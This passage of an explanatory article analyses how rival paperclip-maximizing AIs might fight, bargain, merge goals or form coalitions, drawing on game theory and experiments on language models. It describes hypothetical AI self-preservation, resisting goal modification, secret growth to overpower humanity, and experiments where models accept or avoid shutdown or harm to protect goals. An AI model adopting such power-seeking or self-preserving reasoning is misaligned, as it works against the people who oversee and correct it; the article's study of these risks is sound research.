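# Would Rival Paperclip Maximizers Unite Against the Strongest? Competition and Coalitions Among AI Agents

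## What is a paperclip maximizer, and what changes when there are several?

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Everything else, including people, matters to it only as raw material, a tool or an obstacle. The best-known early version of the example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In it, well-meaning programmers build a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human minds in practically every field, but mistakenly give it the goal of manufacturing paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

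Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, were both discussing the example around 2003, according to the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on an AI safety research site. Yudkowsky has since explained that he intended it to show humans asking for something sensible and the machine's internal processes producing a goal that looks completely arbitrary. Many readers instead took the lesson to be that humans might give a machine the wrong instructions. Either way, the result is an agent whose goal no human shares. Paperclips are only a placeholder for such a goal, which could just as well involve digits of pi.

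Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. For a paperclip maximizer, the number is the count of clips. When it can't be sure what its actions will lead to, it picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. It would take a 60 percent chance of a million clips over a guaranteed half million. According to what Bostrom (2012) called the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so high intelligence would not correct a goal like this one.

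### Why a clip-maker would want power

A paperclip maximizer's utility function contains no term for survival or wealth, but the agent would pursue both as means to making more paperclips. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the first systematic statement of this idea in *The basic AI drives* (2008), arguing that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves from harm, guard their goals against modification and try to acquire resources. Bostrom's 2012 paper explains the reasoning for each goal. An agent that still exists next year can make more clips next year, so it has a reason to stay in existence. It would also try to stop anyone from changing its goal from paperclips to staples, because it judges the change by its current goal, and the change would lead to fewer paperclips. It has a reason to acquire matter and energy because it can turn them into clips, computers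 for planning clip production, or defenses for the factories. Aims like these, which are useful for almost any final goal, are called instrumental goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same argument to explain why AI agents might come to preserve themselves at human expense.

Capping the goal helps less than one might expect. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then, if it has no other use for its resources, keep using them to check the count, because each check slightly raises its confidence that there are 32. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the economist Joshua Gans retells in an article on the "paperclip apocalypse", adds that the machine would be in conflict with people, because they compete with it for resources and threaten clip production, since they might switch it off.

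Philosophers have since found this argument weaker than it first looks, though not worthless. In 2024 Dmitri Gallow accepted that some goals are useful for nearly any end but did not count power among them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, was more sympathetic. Tarsney treats an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that it could bring about from its present position. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely to choose it. But often each position offers something the other lacks. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two options. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12 and leaves the other nine at 1 in 12 each. An agent that cares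 only about avoiding one outcome will take the first option, while an agent that cares only about achieving one outcome will take the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of about 11 percent. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goal.

A paperclip maximizer's goal is known, so that gap matters less for it. Tarsney's other conclusion matters more. Almost any agent of this kind would find absolute or near-absolute power attractive if it had a good chance of getting it. The general argument predicts much less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. A paperclip maximizer close to supremacy has a strong reason to pursue it, but a weak one surrounded by rivals may get more paperclips by not competing for power.

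### One agent, then several

The original thought experiment involves only one maximizer. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that the first superintelligence might well be "unrivalled", able to kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. The 2012 paper mostly keeps to that case but warns that if other agents of similar power exist, or might exist, strategic considerations that nobody fully understands could change the conclusions. For instance, if rivals have already taken the accessible resources, a latecomer may have nothing left to colonize.

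Suppose four agents have strengths of 48, 22, 16 and 14, and assume for simplicity that strengths add up when agents fight on the same side. The first is the dominant agent, meaning that it is stronger than any other single agent. The other three could form a coalition, a group of agents that act together and divide what they gain. No two of them can match the dominant agent, but all three have a combined strength of 52 and can beat it. If the dominant agent grew to 53 while the others stayed the same, it would have a decisive advantage, meaning that it could defeat all the others even if they united.

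With several agents, each one's best plan also depends on the others' plans. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), from Google DeepMind, criticizes AI research for training agents as though the world were a fixed source of feedback, when deploying them changes that world. Game theory deals with this interdependence by looking for an equilibrium, a set of plans, one per agent, where no agent could do better by changing only its own plan, though the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

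### Which maximizers are rivals

Whether two paperclip maximizers are enemies depends on what they count, and descriptions of the thought experiment differ on this. In one version in the Alignment Forum's entry, the agent maximizes the number of items in its own collection. In GreaterWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a version of the entry on another site, the agent counts the items in the universe.

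Suppose two agents each choose whether to spend a year building clip factories or weapons. If both build factories, each ends up with 3 million clips. If one builds weapons while the other builds factories, the armed agent seizes the factories and gets 4 million clips, and the other gets none. If both build weapons, each makes 1 million clips.

| The agent's choice | Own clips, if the other builds | Own clips, if the other arms | All clips, if the other builds | All clips, if the other arms |
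|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Arm | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

An agent that counts only its own clips does better by arming, no matter what the other does (4 million rather than 3 million if the other builds, 1 million rather than 0 if it arms). Both therefore arm and get 1 million each, although both would prefer the 3 million they could have had by building. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of an equilibrium that hurts everyone. An agent that counts all clips does better by building, no matter what the other does. The technology and the temptation to steal are the same in both cases, but the conflict is gone. Such agents could still disagree about which alloy is best, but either would hand its factories to the other, or let the other dismantle it for steel, if that meant more clips overall.

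Two agents are rivals when resources used for one's final goal are lost to the other's. Paperclip maximizers can be rivals because each counts only the clips it owns, or because one wants red clips and another wants blue ones. The difference matters when agents copy themselves. A copy of the red-clip agent is an ally because it wants the same red clips, while a copy of an agent that cares only about its own pile has a separate pile and becomes another competitor. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* draws a similar distinction between two kinds of misbehaving AI. In the classic picture, all running copies of a system share one long-term goal, such as making paperclips. A system that wants reward for its current task shares that goal with hardly any other agent, and one copy would report another for misconduct if that earned it reward.

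*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that an agent may help its copy because it cares about the copy or because the copy happens to want the same things. Cooperation alone doesn't reveal which reason applies, but a researcher can tell them apart by setting the copy's reward against the agent's own. Help based on a shared goal should then stop.

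Even when agents have different goals, one can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney's example is a group ordering pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping just by asking. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, and then an agent that seeks power will to some extent try to take it from others. Tarsney finds this plausible but leaves the formal proof to later work. Paperclip maximizers with different goals are about as far from deferential as agents can be, though that doesn't settle whether they would fight or bargain.

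### Force and markets

What rivals do also depends on whether anything protects property. The usual economic models assume that property is protected and that everyone finds it worthwhile to trade, so an agent that wants steel has to offer something for it. Gans argues that these models don't suit a superintelligence able to take what it wants, by violence or by persuasion. He turns to the "jungle" model that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2007, in which a stronger agent can take things from a weaker one. The model has an equilibrium that is efficient in the economists' sense, meaning that nobody could have more without somebody else having less. If the strongest agent wants an unlimited number of clips, it can hold everything, and the outcome still counts as efficient.

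Gans ranks agents by their individual power. This ranking determines which of two agents would win a conflict, but it leaves out the possibility that the second and third strongest combine against the strongest. Agents can also combine in a market with enforced rules, but there they compete through prices, contracts and refusals to sell, and a dominant agent may be dominant only in wealth. Real cases fall somewhere between open conflict and such a market, because someone has to be strong enough to enforce the rules.

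### How far present AI systems resemble maximizers

Most of the evidence suggests that today's AIs are not much like paperclip maximizers. Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein made this case in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The classic arguments treat an AI's goal as something like a random draw from all possible goals, but large language models learn by imitating human text, and their goals in conversation are vaguely human. They also became excellent reasoners without turning into maximizers of anything. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that a plurality of values, absorbed from human writing, is part of what makes an intelligence adaptable, so a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of it. That may be right about systems trained on human text, but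 it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what kinds of agent are possible.

Experiments in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) also support this. Seven language models chose between pairs of outcomes, and each showed orderly preferences. The models then did writing tasks in which the best entry would win funding for some outcome. A maximizer would try its hardest when offered the outcome it ranked highest. But blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome only 51.2 percent of the time, which is about chance, whereas urging the models to do well produced the better piece in 76.8 percent of comparisons. The models' work did get worse when the prize would fund a clearly harmful cause, which suggests they hadn't just ignored the prize.

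Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in conflicts where it could keep a goal only by doing harm. The model was more likely to do harm when the goal was more important and less likely when the harm was more severe, and the two effects were roughly additive. A paperclip maximizer would give the harm no weight unless it reduced the number of paperclips.

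Perrault and Wilder's own experiment comes closest to the subject of rivals. Their models earned credits for tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep, faced shutdown if their balance fell below zero, and chose between packages that gave credits to both themselves and another model. OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 valued another model's credits as highly as its own if the prompt described that model as its continuation, as a "fork" of itself or as having similar goals, and valued them less otherwise. It often accepted its own shutdown to enrich a "continuation" but almost never to enrich a "fork", though the two descriptions differed only in that word. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 behaved broadly the same way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits equally for nearly every partner, including strangers, and accepted its own shutdown to keep them running, but it was more willing to let a partner be shut down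 if that partner spent its spare credits on video games. A simple count of credits doesn't explain all of this behavior. The researchers caution that a change in framing can change the behavior dramatically.

There are still reasons to study the pure case. Salib and Goldstein themselves note that newer reasoning models go through a second phase of training that rewards correct answers in fields such as mathematics. This phase resembles the training of AlphaZero, a game-playing system known for its alien strategies, and could pull models away from human-like goals. Redwood Research thinks current misbehavior increasingly comes from chasing high scores, and an agent that cares about its own score can have rivals. People also give agents objectives directly, and two agents told to maximize the profits of competing shops have conflicting goals for as long as they follow their instructions, whatever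 their character. Scarcity also causes some conflict by itself, since humans have human values and still fight wars over resources. Treating each agent as a maximizer of a single number makes it possible to work out what follows from conflicting goals alone.

### Four predictions

When several maximizers compete and one is dominant but lacks a decisive advantage, there are four competing predictions. The weaker agents might unite to bring down the leader, because each stands to lose everything if the leader wins. They might settle with the leader, because a war would use up resources that both sides could have turned into clips. They might betray one another, because every ally is also a rival. Or the leader might outgrow them all before they unite.

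## Would two rivals fight, trade or merge their goals?

A coalition depends on deals between its members, and the simplest deal is between two agents, such as a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer. On one view, these rivals are mortal enemies because each does best in a world without the other. They might delay the fight, but no truce could last, because only another AI would be strong enough to enforce it, and that AI would have its own reasons to destroy them both.

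Suppose both agents are growing in secret and are still too weak to defeat humanity. Each can attack the other now or keep waiting. The table gives each agent's percentage chance of eventually winning everything, with the paperclip maximizer's chance first.

| | Pencil maximizer attacks | Pencil maximizer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| Paperclip maximizer waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

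If the pencil maximizer waits, the paperclip maximizer has a 51 percent chance by attacking and a 50 percent chance by waiting. If the pencil maximizer attacks, the paperclip maximizer has a 20 percent chance by attacking back and a 10 percent chance by waiting. Attacking is better either way, and the same reasoning applies to the pencil maximizer. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and end up with a 20 percent chance each when they could have had 50 percent by waiting.

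But this result depends on a small advantage, since striking a rival that waits raises an agent's chances by only one percentage point. If striking lowered those chances to 49%, two agents that trusted each other to wait would both wait. The table also allows only two moves, striking and waiting, so neither agent can make an offer.

### Why some deal beats a fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when war is costly. Two states could instead agree in advance to roughly the settlement a war would produce, and keep what the war would have destroyed. The model requires only two sides that can calculate, so it also applies to maximizers.

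Suppose agents A and B dispute 100 units of resources. A would win a war 60 percent of the time, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, whether or not it won. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 units to B. The total is only 80 because the war would waste 20 units. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 units therefore leaves both better off than fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' losses from fighting as fractions of the prize, A's share can lie anywhere between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

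Two agents can disagree completely about who should get the matter and still both want to avoid wasting it. Their chance of finding a deal depends on the size of the prize, because Fearon measures the losses from war against what the sides could win. If the prize is a galaxy, a few years of wrecked factories hardly count. With losses of 1 unit each, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war shrinks to between 59 and 61. A deal is still possible, but it takes much less to prevent one.

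The deal each side will accept also depends on its attitude to risk. If every unit of resources makes the same number of clips, twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much to a paperclip maximizer, which makes it risk-neutral. Panasenco points out in *Paperclip Maximizer vs Stamp Collector* that such an agent would be indifferent between a guaranteed half of the galaxy and a 50 percent chance of all of it. In the example, A would refuse 49 units, even though accepting them would spare it a 40 percent risk of destruction, because to A destruction is no worse than any other outcome with no clips.

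An agent with diminishing returns would settle for less. If A's utility were the square root of its resources, it would accept as little as 36 guaranteed units instead of a 60 percent chance of 100, even if war cost nothing. B, with the same kind of utility, would accept 16, so both would accept any split that gave A between 36 and 84. A real clip-maker might be a little like this, since it would presumably use the best ore first. But for strictly linear agents, only the costs of war create such a range.

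### How the bargain can fail

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 60 percent and B puts its own at 70 percent. A now values war at 50 units and B at 60, so together they want at least 110 units when only 100 are available. Panasenco describes a paperclip maximizer that would beat a stamp collector 80 percent of the time. If both accept those odds, they can divide the galaxy 80 to 20. If the stamp collector doesn't believe them and holds out for half, the paperclip maximizer may prefer to fight.

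Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this means one knows something the other doesn't. The better-informed side can't always resolve the disagreement by sharing what it knows. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and revealing its war plan would have ruined the plan.

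War can break out even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A knows that it would win 60 percent of the time but doesn't know how much damage a war would do to B. The damage could be 5 units or 25, with equal probability. If A asks for 65 units, B will accept in either case. If A asks for 85, B will accept only if the damage would be 25. Otherwise they fight, and A gets 50 on average. Asking for 85 therefore gives A an average of (85 + 50) / 2 = 67.5 units, which is more than 65. So A does best by asking for 85, even though this creates a 50 percent chance of a war that both would like to avoid. Asking B how much damage it would suffer doesn't help, since B would say 5 in either case.

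*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off and expects AI agents to bring both new kinds of hidden information and new ways around it. It also predicts that, as systems grow more capable, their incentives to keep secrets will matter more than any difficulty in communicating. Current models already depart from their signals. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Anthropic's Claude matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation but exceeded them 70 percent of the time at middle levels.

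Other bargains fail because the sides can't rely on them, even when neither has secrets. Panasenco imagines that the stamp collector has a 20 percent chance of winning today but could later raise it to 90 percent. War costs each side 10 units, so the paperclip maximizer can get 70 units by fighting now. After the shift, war would be worth nothing to it, and the stamp collector would never have to leave it more than 20. The stamp collector would gladly promise it 75 units forever, and both would gain from that deal. But the stamp collector would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong, so the paperclip maximizer attacks today. Fearon explains that a declining side in this position fights because of the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it expects no attack.

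Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that whether the two sides fight depends on the size and speed of the shift in power. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything and both sides value the distant future almost as much as the present. In Powell's version of the model, the declining side will attack if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points in one step. If the same decline comes in many small steps, the two sides may be able to adjust the terms as they go. A rising power can also give up some of its new strength to avoid being attacked.

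*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts these models to a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The state tries to convince its rival that it won't abuse the advantage, whether or not it intends to. This can work only if the rival thinks restraint is possible. A known paperclip maximizer can't persuade its rival, because everyone can infer that it would take whatever it could.

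Steel can become missiles as well as clips, so an agent that hands over a factory to keep the peace makes its rival stronger in the next negotiation. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. In the formal model, this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes the odds of winning, so agents that can hand over resources a little at a time should be able to avoid it.

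A large advantage from striking first can also rule out peace. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins 75 percent of the time if it attacks first and 45 percent if B does. A then needs at least 65 units to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 45, which again adds up to 110 when there are only 100 to share. No division can keep both from attacking if the gap between A's two chances of winning, here 30 points, is larger than the combined costs of war, here 20. The table of paperclips and pencils has the same problem on a smaller scale, since each side needs 51 of the 100 to refrain from attacking. Repeating the game doesn't help either, because an agent destroyed in one round can't retaliate in the next.

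Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often enough by itself to cause war between states. European leaders in 1914 believed this advantage was large, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. More often, the advantage probably narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes the other bargaining problems harder to solve.

Goals that can't be divided are a smaller obstacle to peace than they seem. Two princes can't both sit on the Spanish throne, and an agent that values only a universe made entirely of clips can't share one. But Powell points out that war is itself a lottery, and a destructive one. If A would win 60 percent of the time, the two sides can draw lots with those same odds and avoid the destruction. Both prefer this, even if they like to gamble. According to Fearon, Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction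 contracts for this reason. However, the loser of the draw still has its army and may fight anyway, so this is another problem of keeping promises. An ordinary clip-maker can nearly always agree to a division instead, because paperclips come in small units.

### Why AI might make bargaining harder

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same model to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power, and concludes that bargains would be especially likely to fail. Some of the reasons apply only when one side is human. People may assume that AIs will always be docile and put their own chance of victory at 100 percent. Humans and AIs may also weigh evidence differently, and a weapon that kills one may not harm the other.

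Many of the other reasons also apply to two AIs. A score on a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't measure an AI's chance of winning a war. AI systems are hard to interpret, behave unpredictably in new situations and have no record of past wars from which to estimate the odds. Their power may also shift abruptly. Models have improved fairly steadily with more computing power and data, but Goldstein notes that particular abilities have sometimes appeared suddenly, and AIs that improve AIs could speed up progress further. By Powell's reasoning, sudden jumps rather than steady improvement rule out a deal. An agreement to limit self-improvement would help, but it would also determine who gets to be powerful, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on that.

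Goldstein's remaining worry is that a war could be hard to keep limited once it starts. Human enemies have often stopped at a coastline or refrained from using gas, because each side expected the other to recognize the same limit. AIs may have no cities or civilians for us to spare in return for their sparing ours. This problem looks milder between two AIs. Each would have data centers and power supplies to protect, so they could at least trade threats and concessions of the same kind.

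The case that bargaining would fail more often is therefore strong on measurement and growth, but weaker on differences between the two sides. It also assumes that AIs would bargain with roughly the same tools as states. Unlike states, two AIs might be able to merge their goals.

### Merging instead of dividing

A value merger is an agreement in which agents replace their separate goals with a weighted mixture. LessWrong's *Values handshakes*, an entry on a discussion site about rationality and AI, takes its example from the writer Scott Alexander. A paperclip AI built by humans meets a thumbtack AI built by aliens, and both know that the paperclip AI would win a war 60 percent of the time. Instead of fighting, they could each keep part of the universe, or both rewrite themselves as a single new AI that turns the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

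Merging is attractive partly because it is efficient. Imagine equally strong red-clip and blue-clip agents dividing two ores, with 50 tons of each ore in total. A ton of the first ore makes 2 million red clips or 1 million blue ones, and for the second ore the numbers are reversed. If each agent takes half of each ore, each makes 75 million clips. If red takes all of the first ore and blue all of the second, each makes 100 million. The agents could reach the same result by trading, but each would have to guard its stock and trust the other to deliver. A merged agent would use each ore for the clips it suits best. Shifts in power between the two original agents would also no longer matter, because neither would remain as a rival. That would solve the problem that makes most of the bargains above fail, provided that the merger is real.

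If the red-clip agent is stronger, with a 70 percent chance of winning, the two settle on 70 percent red clips and 30 percent blue. But a merged agent given matching weights, 0.7 points for a red clip and 0.3 for a blue one, would make only red clips if both colors took the same amount of steel, because every ton would score higher as red. It would make blue clips only from material that yields more than 7/3 times as many blue clips as red.

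*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains how weights relate to results. The efficient outcomes, those where more red clips must mean fewer blue ones, form a curve. Maximizing a weighted sum picks the point where the curve's slope matches the weights, and some set of weights will pick any given point. The agents should therefore agree on shares first and then work backwards to the weights. If all material is equally good for both colors, the curve is a straight line. Equal weights then leave the merged agent indifferent between every mix, so it needs a separate rule to make 70 percent red.

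*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) treats the choice of weights as a negotiation between two players who build a machine to act for both. If the players have the same beliefs, they should use one fixed weighted sum, according to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that this changes when the players' beliefs differ. Suppose red expects a survey to find iron on the moon and blue expects it to find none. Both prefer a contract that gives red more weight if there is iron and blue more weight if there isn't, since each expects to gain. Over time, the weight moves toward whichever agent predicted better.

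Strength affects the terms of a merger because neither agent will accept less than it expects from war. In the 60 percent example, both would accept any merger worth between 50 and 70 units to A, and dividing the units by the odds of winning gives A 60. But bargaining power also depends on how much damage each agent would suffer in a war. If the damage would be only 5 units for A and 25 for B, the range runs from 55 to 85, and its midpoint is 70. An agent can therefore improve its terms by becoming able to do more damage, even if it is no more likely to win.

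The main objection to weighting goals by strength is that it rewards building weapons. Suppose A and B have 100 units between them, and A spends 5 on arms to raise its chance of winning from 60 to 70 percent. A merger at the new odds gives A 70 percent of the remaining 95 units, or 66.5, instead of 60. B has the same incentive. If B also spends 5 and brings the odds back to where they started, they share 90 units, so A gets 54 instead of 60 and B gets 36 instead of 40.

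The reply is that if two clever agents can both predict how the arms race would end, they can settle on those terms before building any weapons, and A still gets its 60 units. An agent's potential to arm still counts in its favor, but it gains nothing by actually arming. This works only if the agents meet before they arm and each has an accurate idea of what the other could build. An agent that can arm in secret, fake its strength or drag out the talks while it grows still has reason to do so.

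Continued arming is a better argument against dividing the universe than against merging. In Fearon's model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms influence how states settle their disputes even when they don't fight, so states devote resources to arms in peacetime too. Powell adds that deterring a rival forever can take more resources than trying to eliminate it. If A and B had to use 25 of their 100 units for deterrence, they would have only 75 left to share, less than the 80 that war is worth to them in total. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite related models in which arming for leverage prevents war for a while, but the chance to remove a rival for good undermines the peace later. Merged agents could stop arming against each other, but each would first need to verify that the new agent had the agreed goal and that the other had not kept an unmerged copy of itself.

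## When does it pay weaker agents to ally against the strongest?

With three or more agents, any two can make a deal at the expense of the rest. The "jungle" economy is a model without such deals, in which stronger agents take from weaker ones. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, assume that everyone knows the ranking by strength, that taking uses up no resources and that nobody can form a coalition. The strongest agent therefore takes what it wants most, the second takes what it wants from the remainder, and so on down the ranking. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the jungle model to a paperclip-making AI.

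If there are 100 tons of steel and three agents can use at most 60, 30 and 30 tons, the strongest takes 60, the second 30 and the weakest the last 10. The weaker two get steel only because of the limit on use, and a paperclip maximizer has no such limit. But Piccione and Rubinstein mention that the limit can also be read as the amount an agent can protect. In that case, even a paperclip maximizer would leave some steel to others, because it couldn't guard it all.

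### Letting the weaker agents combine

*Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009) models agents who can form any coalitions and care only about their own rank. Members of a stronger coalition rank above members of a weaker one, and within a coalition the stronger individual ranks higher. A group will break away if all its members would rise in rank, unless the agents it leaves out could retaliate and push a member below its original rank. An arrangement is stable if no group has reason to break away.

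A ranking by individual strength can be stable only if the strongest agent is stronger than all the others combined. With the earlier strengths of 48, 22, 16 and 14, the three weaker agents can unite to move the leader from first place to last, and each of them then moves up one place. The leader can't prevent this alone, because their combined strength is 52 to its 48.

But the leader can ally with agent 16. The pair then has 64 units, and the ranking becomes 48, 16, 22, 14. The other two can't overturn this without agent 16, which has no reason to help them. It is already second, and in a coalition of the three weaker agents it would still be second, behind agent 22. Piccione and Razin prove that a pattern of this kind is stable however the strengths of the various groups compare. The strongest agent allies with the third strongest, the fifth strongest and so on, and the remaining agents,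 including the second strongest, form coalitions in the same way. If the leader disappeared, almost all of its allies would end up in smaller coalitions and fall well down the ranking.

Alliances among near-equals are more fragile. For example, seven agents, A to G, might be so close in strength that the larger group always wins. If A, C, E and G form the top coalition, B and F form the next, and D is alone, then C, E and G could drop A, still outnumber every other existing coalition, and each move up a place. With seven or more such agents, the core, which is the set of arrangements that no group could improve on by breaking away, is always empty. Piccione and Razin still count this arrangement as stable, because C, E and G would be deterred by the risk that A recruits B, D and F and leaves them at the bottom. They acknowledge a standard objection, that agents in such models don't consistently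 foresee where a chain of moves will end.

Paperclip maximizers value clips rather than rank, so an agent that comes second in a coalition of two would care a great deal whether it gets half the steel or almost none.

### Who gains by joining whom

In a contest among three agents, named 4, 3 and 2 for their strengths, any two can beat the third and take everything. The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that allies expect to divide the winnings in proportion to the strength each contributes. Agent 3 would then get 3/5 of the total by allying with agent 2 but only 3/7 by allying with agent 4. Agent 2 would get 2/5 with agent 3 and 2/6 with agent 4. Each of the weaker agents prefers the other, so they unite against the strongest. In general, agents prefer the winning coalition with the least total strength, because a given contribution earns the largest share there.

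Theodore Caplow, another sociologist, had reached a less definite answer in 1956 by assuming that agents want control over one another. Shenoy (1978) explains in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* that agent 3 would rather dominate agent 2 than be junior partner to agent 4. Agent 2 would be the junior partner in either alliance, so Caplow predicted that it would join one of the other two but couldn't say which. Piccione and Razin's ranking model allows the same two alliances, since agent 2 ranks second in both.

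The psychologists W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's theory in 1957 with a board game. On each throw of a die, every player moved forward by the number thrown times their own weight. Two players could form an alliance at any time by agreeing how to split the 100-point prize. They then pooled their positions and weights for the rest of the game. Shenoy reports how often each pair formed in 90 games with weights of 4, 3 and 2.

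| Pair | Shares if spoils follow strength | Shares if the pair splits equally | Games in which it formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 57%, 43% | 50%, 50% | 9 |
| 4 and 2 | 67%, 33% | 50%, 50% | 20 |
| 3 and 2 | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% | 59 |

In the two remaining games, nobody allied. The weaker players teamed up about two-thirds of the time, which fits Gamson's prediction fairly well. But the players were people playing for points, and the rules made every alliance permanent, so they never had to worry about betrayal.

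The preference also depends on how allies share the prize. None of the three agents can win alone and any two can win together, so a strength of 4 is no more useful here than a strength of 2. If agent 2 realizes this, it can ask for half. If every winning pair splits equally, agents 2 and 3 each get half with either partner, so neither has a reason to prefer the other to the leader. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* likewise finds that the rule for dividing the prize can make agents disagree about which coalition to form.

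With four agents, equal sharing can make the weaker ones prefer to join the strongest. Agents 22, 16 and 14 must all unite to beat agent 48, but any one of them can win by joining it. If the winners divide the spoils in proportion to strength, agent 14 gets 14/52, or 27 percent, in the coalition of three and 14/62, or 23 percent, with the leader. The other two also do better in the coalition of three. If the winners share equally, each gets a third in that coalition and half with the leader, so all three would rather join the leader, though it needs only one of them. A leader that can choose how to share can therefore win over a single ally by offering it more than the others can.

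If the strengths are 6, 3 and 2, no alliance helps. The two weaker agents lose even with their combined strength of 5, and the leader wins alone, so it has no reason to share. Vinacke and Arkoff's players mostly recognized this when their weights were 4, 2 and 1, forming no alliance in 60 of 90 games. But in 22 of the other 30, the strongest player took a partner despite not needing one.

### Balancing, bandwagoning and the odds of winning

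Scholars of international relations say that states balance when they ally against the strongest state and bandwagon when they ally with it. The case for balancing is that if the strongest state defeats one rival, it will be stronger when it turns to the next. Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose turned this into a formal theory in *The Balance of Power* (1989). In their models, states try to gain resources but above all to survive, and any coalition with more than half of all resources can take the rest.

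The theory implies that a weak state, however small, survives if some coalition needs it to win. With strengths of 48, 22, 16 and 14, the three weaker agents can beat the leader only if they all join. With strengths of 40, 35, 20 and 5, any two of the first three can win and no coalition ever needs the fourth, so the others can safely divide it up.

A threatened agent can also protect itself and the other weaker agents by giving resources to the strongest. Suppose agent 48, the leader, and agent 22 are about to attack the other two. Agent 16 can give the leader 2 units, which brings it to exactly half of the total. Agent 22 now has to call off the attack, because if the leader gained even one more unit, it could defeat everyone, including agent 22. This works only if everyone knows the strengths exactly and nobody is growing. If agents can grow, a leader at exactly half needs to grow only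 slightly faster than its rivals to take everything.

In all these examples the larger side always wins, but real contests are less predictable. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, review several rules for turning strength into results, including a lottery in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. Under this rule, agents 4, 3 and 2 gain nothing by allying. Agent 3 has a 3/9 chance of winning the whole prize alone. It has a 5/9 chance of winning 3/5 of the prize with agent 2, or a 7/9 chance of winning 3/7 with agent 4, and each option is worth 3/9 of the prize on average. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the formation of alliances in conflict and contests*, found that two of three contestants gain from an alliance only if their combined chance of winning exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

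It does if chances follow the squares of the strengths, so that concentration pays. The results are then as follows.

| Expected share of the prize | Agent 3 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with all three fighting | 31% | 14% |
| Allied with each other | 37% | 24% |
| Allied with agent 4 | 40% | 27% |

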